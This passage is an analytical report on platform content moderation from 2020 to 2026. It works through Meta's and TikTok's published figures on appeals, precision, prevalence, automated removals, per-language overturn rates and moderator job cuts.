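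As a result, appeals fell to nearly zero in every category in the second quarter, as Gizmodo noted. This doesn't mean that people had stopped objecting, because the report counts appeals and has no column for disagreements. The number of posts restored on appeal also stopped being informative. Roughly, it is the product of four things:

posts restored on appeal = wrongful removals × share of their authors who appeal × share of those appeals that the platform reviews × share of those that it decides correctly

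If a platform reviews almost no appeals, it will restore almost nothing on appeal, however many mistakes it makes. Facebook would have wrongly acted on 450,000 harmless items if 2% of its 22.5 million hate speech actions were mistakes, and on 4.5 million if 20% were. In either case, there would have been too few appeals to calculate a meaningful overturn rate.

YouTube kept appeals open, and its overturn rate doubled. This made the company look bad, but it also showed publicly that its removals had become less accurate. Facebook's accuracy may have fallen by more or less than YouTube's, but a reader who saw only the number of successful appeals would have thought Facebook was the more careful company.

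Facebook restored some posts that nobody had formally appealed, including 533,000 removed under its terrorism rules and 135,000 removed under its organised hate rules. Gizmodo found the sudden rise curious. Rosen had partly explained it on the press call, saying that teams looked at disagreements "in aggregate" to find potential problems and that the report counted the resulting corrections as restored without an appeal. In his written announcement, he said that Facebook reviewed "many of these instances", which sounds more like checking individual posts.

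These restorations equalled about 6% of the items Facebook acted on for terrorism and 3% for organised hate. YouTube, with appeals open, reinstated only 1.4% of the videos it removed. If Facebook had acted on most of the restored posts in the same quarter and was right to restore them, at least 6% of its terrorism actions were mistakes.

By looking at disagreements in aggregate, Facebook can find some mistakes much more easily than others. If a reviewer wrongly labels a news photograph as terrorist propaganda and software removes 50,000 copies, thousands of people may object to the same decision, and Facebook can restore every copy at once. If a classifier misreads a single sarcastic comment, one objection from its author doesn't form a pattern. The half a million restored posts could therefore have come from a handful of large errors, while hundreds of thousands of unrelated mistakes went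 uncorrected.

ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked in *Facebook's transparency reporting continues to obscure the scope and impact* why Facebook was restoring posts without an appeal. It also wanted separate figures for actions by software and by people, which would have shown whether the mistakes came mainly from automation.

Facebook could have estimated its overturn rate without reviewing every appeal. A random sample of 1,000 appeals would have given the rate to within about three percentage points, and 1,000 reviews are very few for a company with thousands of reviewers. Publishing its precision would have been better, because precision also covers posts whose users never appealed. The company, now called Meta, began publishing it only in 2025.

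## Meta from January 2025: higher thresholds and fewer removals

Meta raised its thresholds in 2025 because it had concluded that it was removing too many harmless posts, whereas YouTube and Facebook had changed their enforcement in 2020 because they had lost reviewers. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* quotes a December 2024 statement by Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, that "our error rates are too high". Mark Zuckerberg announced the new approach in a video on 7 January 2025.

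### Changes to enforcement and changes to the rules

Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* lists three changes to enforcement. Automated filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported the post. It would also raise the confidence threshold its software must meet before removing anything.

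According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its automated systems and kept those that made too many mistakes switched off while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers additional signals, raised its thresholds, and in some cases required "multiple layers of review" before a removal. The report used softer language than Meta had in January about the policy on lesser violations, saying the company was "relying more" on user reports. Meta still searched for some of this material, such as bullying, and hid it from teenagers.

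As part of the changes announced in January, Meta also ended fact-checking in the US, replaced it with notes written by users, and dropped restrictions on some statements about immigration and gender. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Changes Are Going to Have a Real World Impact* (Kayyali, 2025), the rewritten hateful conduct policy specifically allows more hateful content about transgender people, immigrants and women.

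Meta's looser hate speech rules also reduce removals, so hate speech is a poor category for judging the effect of the thresholds. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, which Engadget describes as its lowest figure since 2018. That is 85% less than in the third quarter of 2020, but the count doesn't separate posts that Meta now allows from posts that it still bans but no longer finds.

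The changes also varied by country. Fact-checking continued in the EU, where Facebook reduced the distribution of 9 million fact-checked items in the first half of 2025. But Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to findings by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar reported in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

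### What happens to posts below a higher threshold

Raising the removal threshold gives reviewers more work if the platform sends them the posts that software no longer removes. In the example of a million posts, software removed the 4,000 posts that scored above 0.95. Suppose the platform raises the threshold to 0.98, and 2,000 of those posts fall below it. Of these, 1,910 break the rule and 90 don't.

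If accurate reviewers check all 2,000, the platform avoids 90 wrongful removals and misses no extra violations. If it waits for user reports instead, it avoids the same 90 removals without any extra reviews, but leaves up as many as 1,910 violations, or 21 for every wrongful removal it avoids. Meta's policy for lesser violations is closer to the second option.

Requiring a second reviewer to agree also reduces wrongful and correct removals. In the same example, reviewers who were right 90% of the time removed 5,400 of the 6,000 violations in the review band, along with 400 harmless posts. If second reviewers check those 5,800 posts with the same accuracy, and a post comes down only when both agree, the platform removes 4,860 violations and 40 harmless posts. Wrongful removals fall by 90%, while missed violations in the band rise from 600 to 1,140.

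That calculation assumes the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two people who both misread a slang term will agree on the wrong answer, so the real reduction would be smaller. Meta's "layers" may also include software as well as people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions making better use of a system called Dynamic Multi Review to reduce over-enforcement, but doesn't give the system's error rate.

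### Meta's count of its own mistakes

Meta has published the following figures on its mistakes since the change:

| Period | Meta's figure | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% of removals may have been mistakes | Excludes action against large spam attacks |
| January–March 2025 | Half as many mistakes as in late 2024 | US |
| April–June 2025 | Over 75% fewer mistakes per week since the effort began | US |
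| July–September 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| October–December 2025 | Roughly the same rate of mistakes, apart from a brief bug | Worldwide |
| End of June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The first precision figures came only in the third quarter of 2025, so they can't confirm the earlier falls in the US. They suggest progress on Instagram, where the share of removals that were mistakes fell from up to 13% to about 8% in less than a year, but the share barely changed on Facebook.

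Meta's own labellers produce these figures. Meta may have two people check a sampled post and a third settle any disagreement, which should catch some careless errors. The measurement covers "the majority" of enforcement actions and Meta is still extending it, so some of the change on Instagram could come from a change in what Meta measures. When counting wrongful removals, Meta uses the precision of a broader group for any group of posts with too few samples. This could hide an unusually bad result in a small category.

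The number of mistakes is still large. Nightingale gives 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day combined. At precision of roughly 90% and 87% respectively, those counts imply around 365 million total removals on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram.

Meta's other measure, the share of all content wrongly removed, was under 0.1% and would barely show a change in accuracy. Meta said people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the two apps that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, Meta removed about 0.25% of it and wrongly removed 0.026%. Four times as many mistakes would still have been only about 0.1%.

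### How much came from removing less

A platform can reduce its mistakes by choosing more carefully what to remove or by removing less:

wrongful removals = removals × (1 − precision)

Meta's December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80–90%. By the third quarter of 2025, precision on Facebook was about 90%. The share of removals that were wrong had therefore fallen by half at most, and may not have changed. If precision in the US was similar, better decisions alone can't explain a 75% fall in mistakes there.

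The next table shows how far removals would have to fall to account for the rest, if precision ended at 90%. The last column shows how many correct removals Meta would lose for each mistake it avoided.

| Precision at the start | Fall in removals if mistakes halve | Fall in removals if mistakes drop 75% | Correct removals lost per mistake avoided, with a 75% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 50% | 2.3 |
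| 85% | 25% | 63% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 9 |

In the middle row, 15 of every 100 removals at the start are mistakes. A 75% drop in mistakes leaves 3.75, which at 90% precision means 37.5 removals. Meta would have made 62.5 fewer removals, of which about 11 were mistakes and 51 were correct. By the reasoning used earlier to set thresholds, this tradeoff is justified only if a wrongful removal does at least 4.6 times as much harm as a missed violation.

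Meta might still remove some of those 51 violations after users report them, but they would then count as removals again. The total would stay at 37.5 only if Meta left up a similar number of other violations or if people posted fewer violations.

Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, according to Engadget. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by up to 50%.

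Comparing over a longer period gives a similar result. In the first quarter of 2024, Facebook removed over 1.1 billion pieces of content whose authors were eligible for a notification, according to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*. The implied total for the third quarter of 2025 is 365 million removals, about two thirds fewer. However, the two totals may cover different kinds of removal, and spam attacks can change either total by hundreds of millions.

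SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, called the fall in mistakes a by-product of reduced proactive enforcement, and Social Media Today made a similar argument. The arithmetic supports this explanation for a large part of the fall. Users still benefit when a harmless post stays up, whether Meta judged it more accurately or never looked at it. Meta acknowledged that it was acting on less content partly because of the changes it had made to reduce mistakes.

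The calculation has a serious weakness because it combines a fall in mistakes in the US with precision measured worldwide. If precision in the US rose from 85% to 95%, Meta could have cut mistakes by 75% while removing only 25% less. According to its quarterly reports, Meta made its changes in the US first, so US precision may well have risen above the world average.

Spam also complicates the comparison, because the December estimate left out action against large spam attacks, while the later precision figures may include it. If half of all removals are spam and 97% of those are correct, overall precision of 90% means that only 83% of non-spam removals are correct. In that case, non-spam precision would have been no better in late 2025 than in Meta's December estimate, and the fall in non-spam mistakes would have to come entirely from fewer removals.

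### Prevalence after the change

Meta's main defence is that users didn't see much more prohibited content. In Meta's account, prevalence stayed largely the same for most kinds of violation while mistakes in the US halved. The company has published figures mainly for the exceptions:

| Share of views | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
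| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram: violent and graphic content | – | – | – | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Facebook: bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | – | – | – |
| Facebook: adult nudity and sexual activity | – | – | – | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Instagram: adult nudity and sexual activity | – | – | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | – |

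A dash means Meta's announcement gave no figure. Two of the late-2025 figures, for violent content on Facebook and nudity on Instagram, come from the March 2026 release *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. The other two come from Meta's later report on the first half of 2026, which is a separate document.

Violent and graphic content's share of Facebook views was about three times as large in mid-2026 as before the change. Meta attributed the first rise partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. For the second quarter of 2025, it cited only the changes made to reduce mistakes. It attributed the third-quarter rise largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples, and the 2026 rise to "real world events".

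All of these explanations could be true, and the published figures don't show how much of the increase each accounts for. But Meta's own explanation for early 2025 confirms that removing less contributed to the increase. When Meta adjusted its proactive detection in late 2025, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook fell by about a fifth, according to the company. The size of that drop is some evidence that labelling and world events didn't cause the whole earlier rise.

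The prevalence of bullying first rose by only 0.01 percentage points, or roughly 15% of the earlier level, which Meta blamed on a spike in sharing in March. It rose again on Facebook in the third quarter, which Meta attributed mainly to the new labelling. These rises are small and partly disputed, but they are better evidence that more people were seeing bullying than the 20% drop in proactive detection from which Social Media Today drew that conclusion. The proactive rate falls automatically when a platform waits for reports before acting, so the drop alone doesn't show that more people were seeing bullying.

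The later fall in nudity on Facebook is the clearest case of improvement without a return to the old approach. Meta credits its use of language models to close gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had announced in March that it would use AI tools to measure prevalence in its next reports, so the figures for late 2025 and mid-2026 may not be fully comparable.

For the remaining categories, prevalence hardly moved, even if Meta gave up so many correct removals. One reason may be that Meta had been removing only a small share of violations before the change. In 2021, for example, its staff estimated that it removed 3–5% of hate speech. If that share was 5%, halving removals would raise prevalence only from 0.050% to about 0.051%, and a published range like "0.05–0.06%" wouldn't show the difference.

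Limits on distribution may also have held prevalence down. In the EU, Facebook reduced the distribution of 285,000 pieces of violent and graphic content in the first half of 2025 and removed only 26,000.

Prevalence measures violations of the current rules, so the kind of post attacking immigrants that Meta banned in 2024 but allows in 2025 is no longer counted. The prevalence of hateful conduct could therefore stay the same or fall while users see more of what Meta used to call hate speech.

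### Automation and appeals in Europe

Meta's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act contain details that its worldwide reports lack, including how many removals software made. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary content in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings. Software made 81% of those removals. For Instagram, Meta (2025) lists 14.3 million removals, 86% of them automated.

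| | Facebook: automated share of removals | Facebook: overturn rate | Instagram: automated share of removals | Instagram: overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 92% | 59% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 89% | 16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 59% | 21% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 61% | 19% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% | over 99% | 22% |
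| All removals | 81% | 35% | 86% | 37% |

The two apps have the same Community Standards, but software made 61% of removals for violence and incitement on Instagram and only 11% on Facebook. The overturn rates were nearly the same, at 19% and 16%. The gap would probably have been bigger if automated decisions in this category had been far less accurate than human ones. This is a weak test, because the apps have different users and kinds of posts, and the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

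Nudity removals were highly automated, yet more than half of the people who appealed one got their post back. This may be because software misjudges a lot of art, medical images and swimwear, or because people who post real pornography rarely appeal. Restored posts equalled 8% of nudity removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram. If Meta was right to restore them, the share of mistaken removals was probably at least that high.

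Unlike Facebook's figures from the spring of 2020, these cover a period when appeals were working. Across Facebook and Instagram, half of users' appeals against action on their own content or accounts received a decision within 0.9 hours. The figures also allow a rough estimate of what share of wrongly removed posts Meta restored, which YouTube's 2020 figures didn't. If 10% of Facebook's EU removals were mistakes, as the later worldwide precision figure suggests, there were about 2.4 million mistakes. Meta restored 786,000 posts after appeals, about a third of that number. The same calculation for Instagram, assuming 13% of removals were mistakes, gives 30%.

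These shares hold only if Europe was close to the world average and precision was about the same a few months earlier. If precision was lower in early 2025, an even smaller share of people got their posts back. Some wronged users may also have had less reason to appeal, because Meta had expanded a scheme that lets people clear a first strike for a minor violation by completing a short course. Meta says the scheme removed over two million strikes.

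On Facebook, users won 31% of appeals against reduced distribution and 35% of appeals against removal. The first figure was lower because users rarely won the many appeals over fact-checked posts. For violent and graphic content, however, users won 59% of appeals against reduced distribution and 22% of appeals against removal. This difference would be expected if Meta limits the reach of such posts at a lower classifier score than it requires for removal. All of the distribution limits on violent content were automated. A platform that raises its removal threshold but keeps limiting the reach of uncertain posts can still make many mistakes. Meta's precision figures count content it removed, so they probably leave out mistakes in limiting reach.

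### Error rates by language

The EU reports also include an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. Unlike the overturn rate used so far, this rate includes actions that nobody appealed in its denominator. Meta calls it an approximate indicator of accuracy, since some restored posts did break the rules and many posts removed by mistake are never restored.

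For Facebook and Instagram together, the rate was 4.1%. For ordinary content on Facebook, Meta also gives a rate for each official EU language:

| Language | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

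Every language has a higher rate than the combined 4.1%. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the combined and language figures must cover different material. Meta's definition of the combined rate refers to "entities", which could include accounts and advertisements. That may not explain the whole gap, because even if all 786,000 posts that Facebook restored after appeals had been automated removals, they would equal only 4.1% of its automated removals of ordinary content. The language figures probably leave out many removals, perhaps spam or images with no identifiable language.

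Among the posts these figures cover, at least 23% of automated removals in Italian and at least 11% in English were mistakes, assuming Meta's reversals were correct. Both rates are higher than the roughly 10% that Meta later reported for Facebook as a whole, although the periods and the kinds of content differ.

The ranking is also unexpected, because classifiers usually have less training data in small languages, yet Estonian and Slovenian have some of the lowest reversal rates and Spanish and Italian some of the highest. The software may be more accurate in Estonian, or Meta may apply it there only to the clearest cases. Fewer Estonian speakers may appeal, or Meta may find fewer of its mistakes in Estonian. According to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators in late 2025 but only three for Estonian, two for Latvian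 and one for Maltese. Where hardly anyone can judge an appeal in the original language, a low reversal rate isn't good evidence of accuracy.

Meta also uses appeals as a warning system. Before launching a new classifier, the company runs it on current posts without letting it act, and human reviewers check what it would have done. After the launch, engineers track the number of actions and appeals and the share of appeals that succeed, and may investigate if these look abnormal. Mistakes in a language whose speakers seldom appeal are less likely to trigger an investigation.

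### Relying on user reports

EFF, the digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes. In January 2025 EFF pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that the lighter restrictions would apply to everyone, not only to disputed topics in US politics. Waiting for user reports could reduce such censorship, since software would no longer search for lesser violations in posts that nobody objects to. But it could also let the people who report most decide which posts get reviewed, including people who report a group because they dislike it.

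The policy works only if people report violations and Meta acts on valid reports. Meta's EU figures partly show whether it acts on them, because users there can appeal when Meta leaves up something they reported. In the first half of 2025, they filed 1.94 million such appeals over ordinary content on Facebook, and Meta then removed 190,000 items, or about 10%. On Instagram, they filed 515,000 appeals and Meta removed 40,000 items, or 8%.

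These are some of the few published counts of missed violations, and they include only cases in which someone reported a post, disagreed with Meta's answer and asked again. Many violations will never have gone through all those steps. These appeals also succeed much less often than appeals from people whose own posts were removed, which could mean that Meta is usually right to leave reported posts up, or that the second review repeats the mistakes of the first.

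EU law gives users a separate way to report content they believe is illegal. According to Meta, people review all these notices except duplicates, which receive the decision a person made on the original notice. On Facebook, about 19% of notices in the first half of 2025 led to a removal or restriction.

For the second half of the year, the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculated that Facebook took 9 moderation actions for every 100 reported items and Instagram took 19, compared with 53 at YouTube and 64 at X. The EU's standard reporting templates took effect between the two periods, so Facebook's apparent decline may partly reflect a new way of counting. The gap between companies doesn't prove that Meta rejects more valid reports, because its users may report more legal content. But Facebook acted on only 3 of every 100 items from trusted flaggers, the organisations that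 EU regulators recognise as experts in finding illegal content, compared with 62 at TikTok. Careless reporting is a less convincing explanation for that gap, although trusted flaggers submitted few reports.

The European Commission has also reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not given users legally compliant ways to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*. The finding concerns illegal content, which Meta still searches for automatically. For lesser violations, Meta relies much more on user reports, so a confusing report form could leave up a post that software would have removed in 2024.

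## TikTok's moderation job cuts of 2024 and 2025

While Meta was raising its thresholds, TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was closing moderation teams. TikTok presented software as a faster and more accurate replacement for some of its staff. It didn't say that it had been removing too many harmless videos.

The table below combines The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) and AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025).

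| Date | Place | Jobs | Reported replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Netherlands | 300, the whole moderation team | Not specified |
| October 2024 | Malaysia | about 500, mostly moderators | Software |
| October 2024 | UK | at least 125 at risk | Software and more work with contractors |
| February 2025 | Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa | no number given | Not specified |
| July 2025 | Berlin | 150, the whole moderation team | Software and contractors |
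| August 2025 | London | several hundred at risk | Software, other European offices and contractors |

The British figures are the least certain. TikTok had about 500 people in its UK safety division in 2024, according to the Communication Workers Union (CWU). When the union surveyed them, 125 of the 127 who replied said their jobs were at risk, so the true number was at least 125 and could have been far higher. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) puts the 2025 figure at more than 400. TikTok described that round as a continuation of the previous year's reorganisation, so the two figures may include some of the same jobs.

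### Software, contractors or another office

In its October 2024 email to UK staff, TikTok wrote that moderation had become harder because volumes fluctuated and harmful content had become more varied. It wanted to use more "advanced technology" for accuracy and consistency, and to work more closely with outside contractors. TikTok said the cuts in Berlin were meant to improve efficiency and those in London to concentrate its work in fewer places. It also argued that software removes videos before people see them and spares moderators some of the most distressing material.

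Malaysia is the only place in the table where software appears to have simply replaced moderators. AFP reported that the work of those laid off in London would go to other European offices and some contractors, which moves human review without necessarily reducing it. The accounts of the Berlin and London cuts don't include figures for how many jobs were replaced by software and how many were moved to other people.

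Under the earlier cost formulas, better software reduces the number of posts worth sending to a human reviewer, while lower reviewer wages increase it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that some moderators working for the contractor Teleperformance in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in the UK.

A drop in reviewers' accuracy can outweigh this difference in pay. In the earlier example, a drop from 90% to 80% would slightly narrow the review band even if each review cost only an eighth as much. TikTok's contractors may well have been as accurate as the people they replaced, but the accounts of the cuts don't compare the two groups' accuracy.

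According to TikTok's EU reports, the number of people moderating EU content fell from 6,354 in mid-2024 to 3,674 at the end of 2025, a drop of 2,680, or 42%. The European cuts with published numbers explain at most about 975 of those losses, assuming that every British job at risk was cut and had counted towards the EU total. At least 1,700 other moderators therefore left, moved to different work or were no longer counted.

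If the EU count includes contractors, moving work from employees to contractors wouldn't lower it, so nearly all of the drop is lost human review. If the count covers only TikTok's own employees, contractors may have taken over some of the work.

### Strikes in Berlin and questions in Parliament

The Berlin team reviewed videos for the German-speaking market, which has about 32 million users according to the union ver.di. Each moderator checked up to 1,000 videos a day, so a team of 150 could have made up to 150,000 decisions daily.

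Ver.di asked for severance pay and a one-year notice period. It said TikTok refused to negotiate. Its members held two one-day strikes in late July 2025. The Guardian reports that after the first strike, TikTok warned staff that anyone protesting during working hours must notify their manager and request leave. German law doesn't require strikers to do this.

Ver.di's objections included employees' complaints that the software classified videos showing things like a rainbow Pride flag as harmful and missed material that did break the rules. The complaints don't show how common either error was. The union also worried that contractors would watch the same graphic videos without the mental health support that TikTok's own staff received. In London, the CWU called the software "hastily developed" and "immature".

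In October 2025, Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) and several campaigners asked the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to investigate TikTok's moderation job cuts, according to the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, accused TikTok of backtracking, and LBC quotes her as saying that the company was cutting staff it had called critical only a few months earlier.

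TikTok replied that its own analysis predicted a "positive impact on user safety". Nation.Cymru reports that TikTok shared neither the data behind this claim nor a risk assessment, and that Onwurah said the company had "come up empty". TikTok responded by citing its quarterly statistics, which showed that it found over 99% of removed content before anyone reported it and removed more than 90% before anyone had watched it. Both statistics leave out harmful content that TikTok missed, so they don't answer the committee's question.

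When asked about TikTok's changes, Virkkunen (2025) replied in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Digital Services Act sets no specific rules on moderation resources. Platforms must still devote enough resources to moderate diligently, and qualified staff should ensure fair decisions when users complain. The Commission said it was monitoring TikTok and would take formal steps if appropriate.

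The Berlin government gave a similar answer to a Green member of the state parliament, Wapler (2025), in *Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok*. It said platforms could generally choose who or what moderates their content. Germany's state media regulators use AI to find possibly illegal content but believe a person should always decide whether to remove it, although the law doesn't require this.

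### What TikTok means by 80%

During the first cuts, TikTok said that automated technology removed 80% of violating content. By the London announcement, the figure was over 85%. Both figures are software's share of the videos TikTok removed, so they don't account for violations still online.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024) states that its technology "now removes 80% of violative videos", up from 62% the year before. The quarterly totals show that this is a share of the videos TikTok removed, although the wording can suggest a share of all rule-breaking videos on the app. According to Daily Pakistan, TikTok removed 189 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, and software detected 163.9 million of them, or 86.7%. This matches the "over 85%" that TikTok gave in August.

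Like the proactive rate, the automated share of removals can rise while recall falls. If software removes 400 of 1,000 violating videos and people remove 100, the automated share is 80%. If TikTok then dismisses some reviewers and the rest remove only 70, the share rises to 85%, but recall falls from 50% to 47%.

The next table adds two later quarters from IT-Online. The shares are calculated from the totals.

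| Worldwide | Videos removed | Removed by software | Automated share | Videos restored | Restored as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 189 million | 163.9 million | 86.7% | 7.4 million | 3.9% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% | 8.4 million | 4.8% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 96.7% | 8.8 million | 4.8% |

The latest worldwide share is 97.4%, which allAfrica reported for the second quarter of 2026. For the EU, Social Media Today reports 94.1% for the first half of 2026 and specifies that these removals happened without human review.

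Almost all of the jump in the automated share of removals in early 2026 came from a drop in removals not made by software. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, these fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million, while removals by software rose by 25.4 million. The drop alone would have raised the automated share from 87.0% to 96.2%, while the increase in software removals alone would have raised it to 88.7%.

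Software may have reached these videos before a person did. TikTok may also have changed what it counts as automated. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* says it was testing large language models in moderation, and if those models took over decisions that people used to make, the resulting removals would probably count as automated. Or people may have stopped removing some videos that software didn't remove either. Total removals rose, but that doesn't rule this out, because software may have removed more videos of other kinds.

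### More restored videos after the 2025 cuts

TikTok (2026) presents the share of removed videos that it later restored as a measure of accuracy, writing that the share was below 5% in the last quarter of 2025. It was 4.8%, up from 3.9% in the spring, before the Berlin and London cuts. At the spring rate, TikTok would have restored about 6.9 million videos that quarter instead of 8.4 million.

The timing fits the idea that losing reviewers led to more mistakes, but there are other possible causes. Edited media and AI-generated content made up 13.8% of removed videos in the first quarter of 2025, according to ICT Frame's *TikTok Removes 211 Million Videos in Q1 2025*, and 34.4% in the third, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. If software or reviewers find such videos harder to judge, the restored share could have risen without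 any job cuts. More creators may also have appealed, or TikTok may have handled appeals faster. Some of the restored videos had probably been removed in an earlier quarter.

The share could also understate a decline in accuracy. A platform that checks fewer appeals restores fewer posts, however many mistakes it makes, as happened when Facebook suspended appeals in 2020. All three quarters in the table come after the Dutch and Malaysian cuts, so they can't show the effect of those cuts.

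In the first quarter of 2026, removals without software fell by 16.7 million, equal to 9% of that quarter's total, but the restored share rose by only about 0.03 percentage points. If software had taken over all of those decisions and made mistakes in an extra 10% of them, and TikTok had restored half of the affected videos, the restored share would have risen by about 0.45 points. A large drop in accuracy on those videos therefore seems unlikely, unless TikTok restored far fewer than half of the affected videos.

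### The accuracy figures for the EU

TikTok's EU reports directly state an accuracy rate for automated moderation. The first figure below comes from *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024), and the next two come from TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports, published in February and August. Social Media Today reports the last figure and most of the staffing figures. The error rate is 100% minus the reported accuracy, and a dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

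| EU | Items removed | Automated share | Error rate | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | over 22 million | 80% of videos | 0.9% | 6,354 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 22.7 million | – | 0.88% | 5,807 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 27.8 million | – | 0.8% | 26% fewer than in September 2023 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 112 million | 93.8% | 2.4% | 3,674 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 104 million | 94.1% | – | 3,738 |

The error rate stayed just under 1% through the first cuts and the loss of more than 500 EU moderators in late 2024, then tripled in the half-year when TikTok was cutting jobs in Berlin and London. At first sight, this is the strongest evidence in the published figures that the cuts made moderation worse.

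But the figures for the two halves of 2025 aren't directly comparable. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later report included comments for the first time, which probably explains why removals quadrupled. If other content still accounted for about 28 million removals and kept an error rate of 0.8%, an error rate of 2.9% on comments would explain the whole increase in the overall error rate. A higher rate for comments is plausible because they are short and often depend on the video or an earlier reply for context.

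TikTok may also have changed how it measures accuracy. It reported that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in late 2025 were "confirmed as correct", which appears to be a measure of precision. Its earlier announcements gave an "accuracy rate" without defining it. If that rate also counted decisions to leave content up, it would be close to 100% almost regardless of how well the software worked. In the invented example of a million posts, decisions are correct for about 99.4% of all posts even when 29% of removals are mistakes.

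The EU error rate also looks too low to apply worldwide. At that rate, 2.4%, software would have wrongly removed 4.3 million of the 178.0 million videos it took down in early 2026. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos that quarter, so the other 4.5 million would have to come from the 6.0 million videos removed by means other than software. TikTok would have had to reverse three quarters of those removals. If it reversed a fifth of them instead, it would have restored about 4.3% of the videos that software removed. This calculation ignores delays between removal and restoration, but the totals were stable enough that delays are unlikely to change the result much.

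EU law lets users challenge moderation decisions before a certified dispute settlement body. In the second half of 2024, these bodies closed 59 TikTok cases. They disagreed with the company in 17, agreed with it in 13 and closed the other 29 without a formal decision. People who pursue a dispute that far probably have better arguments than most, so these outcomes are weak evidence of TikTok's overall error rate.

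### Moderators by language

The number of moderators for some languages had fallen before TikTok announced any of these cuts. Kroet reports the following numbers of EU moderators:

| Moderators for | Oct–Dec 2023 | Jan–Jun 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,334 | 1,498 | −36% |
| German | 837 | 597 | −29% |
| French | 650 | 634 | −2% |
| No particular language | 413 | 1,508 | +265% |
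| Total | 6,287 | 6,354 | +1% |

Moderators who are not assigned to a particular language review material such as photos and profiles. If the total includes them, the number assigned to a language fell 18%, from 5,874 to 4,846, even though the total rose slightly. German-speaking users had good reason to care about this change, which was larger than the later closure of the Berlin team.

TikTok had very few moderators to lose in small languages: six for Estonian, ten each for Latvian and Lithuanian, and eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian. It had none for Maltese or Irish, but its claim to cover at least one official language of every EU country was true because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland. As at Meta, such small teams could check only a limited number of decisions in their language, and TikTok's EU-wide error rate isn't broken down by language.

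### Missed violations

TikTok's removal, restoration and accuracy figures do not measure how much harmful content stayed up. The closest thing to evidence is the share of uploads that TikTok removed, which fell from about 0.7% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 0.5% in the fourth. Removals fell by 7% over that period, so uploads must have grown by roughly 10% or more, even allowing for rounding. The share may have fallen because TikTok missed more violations after it cut reviewers, because users posted a smaller share of violating videos, or because TikTok relaxed some rules.

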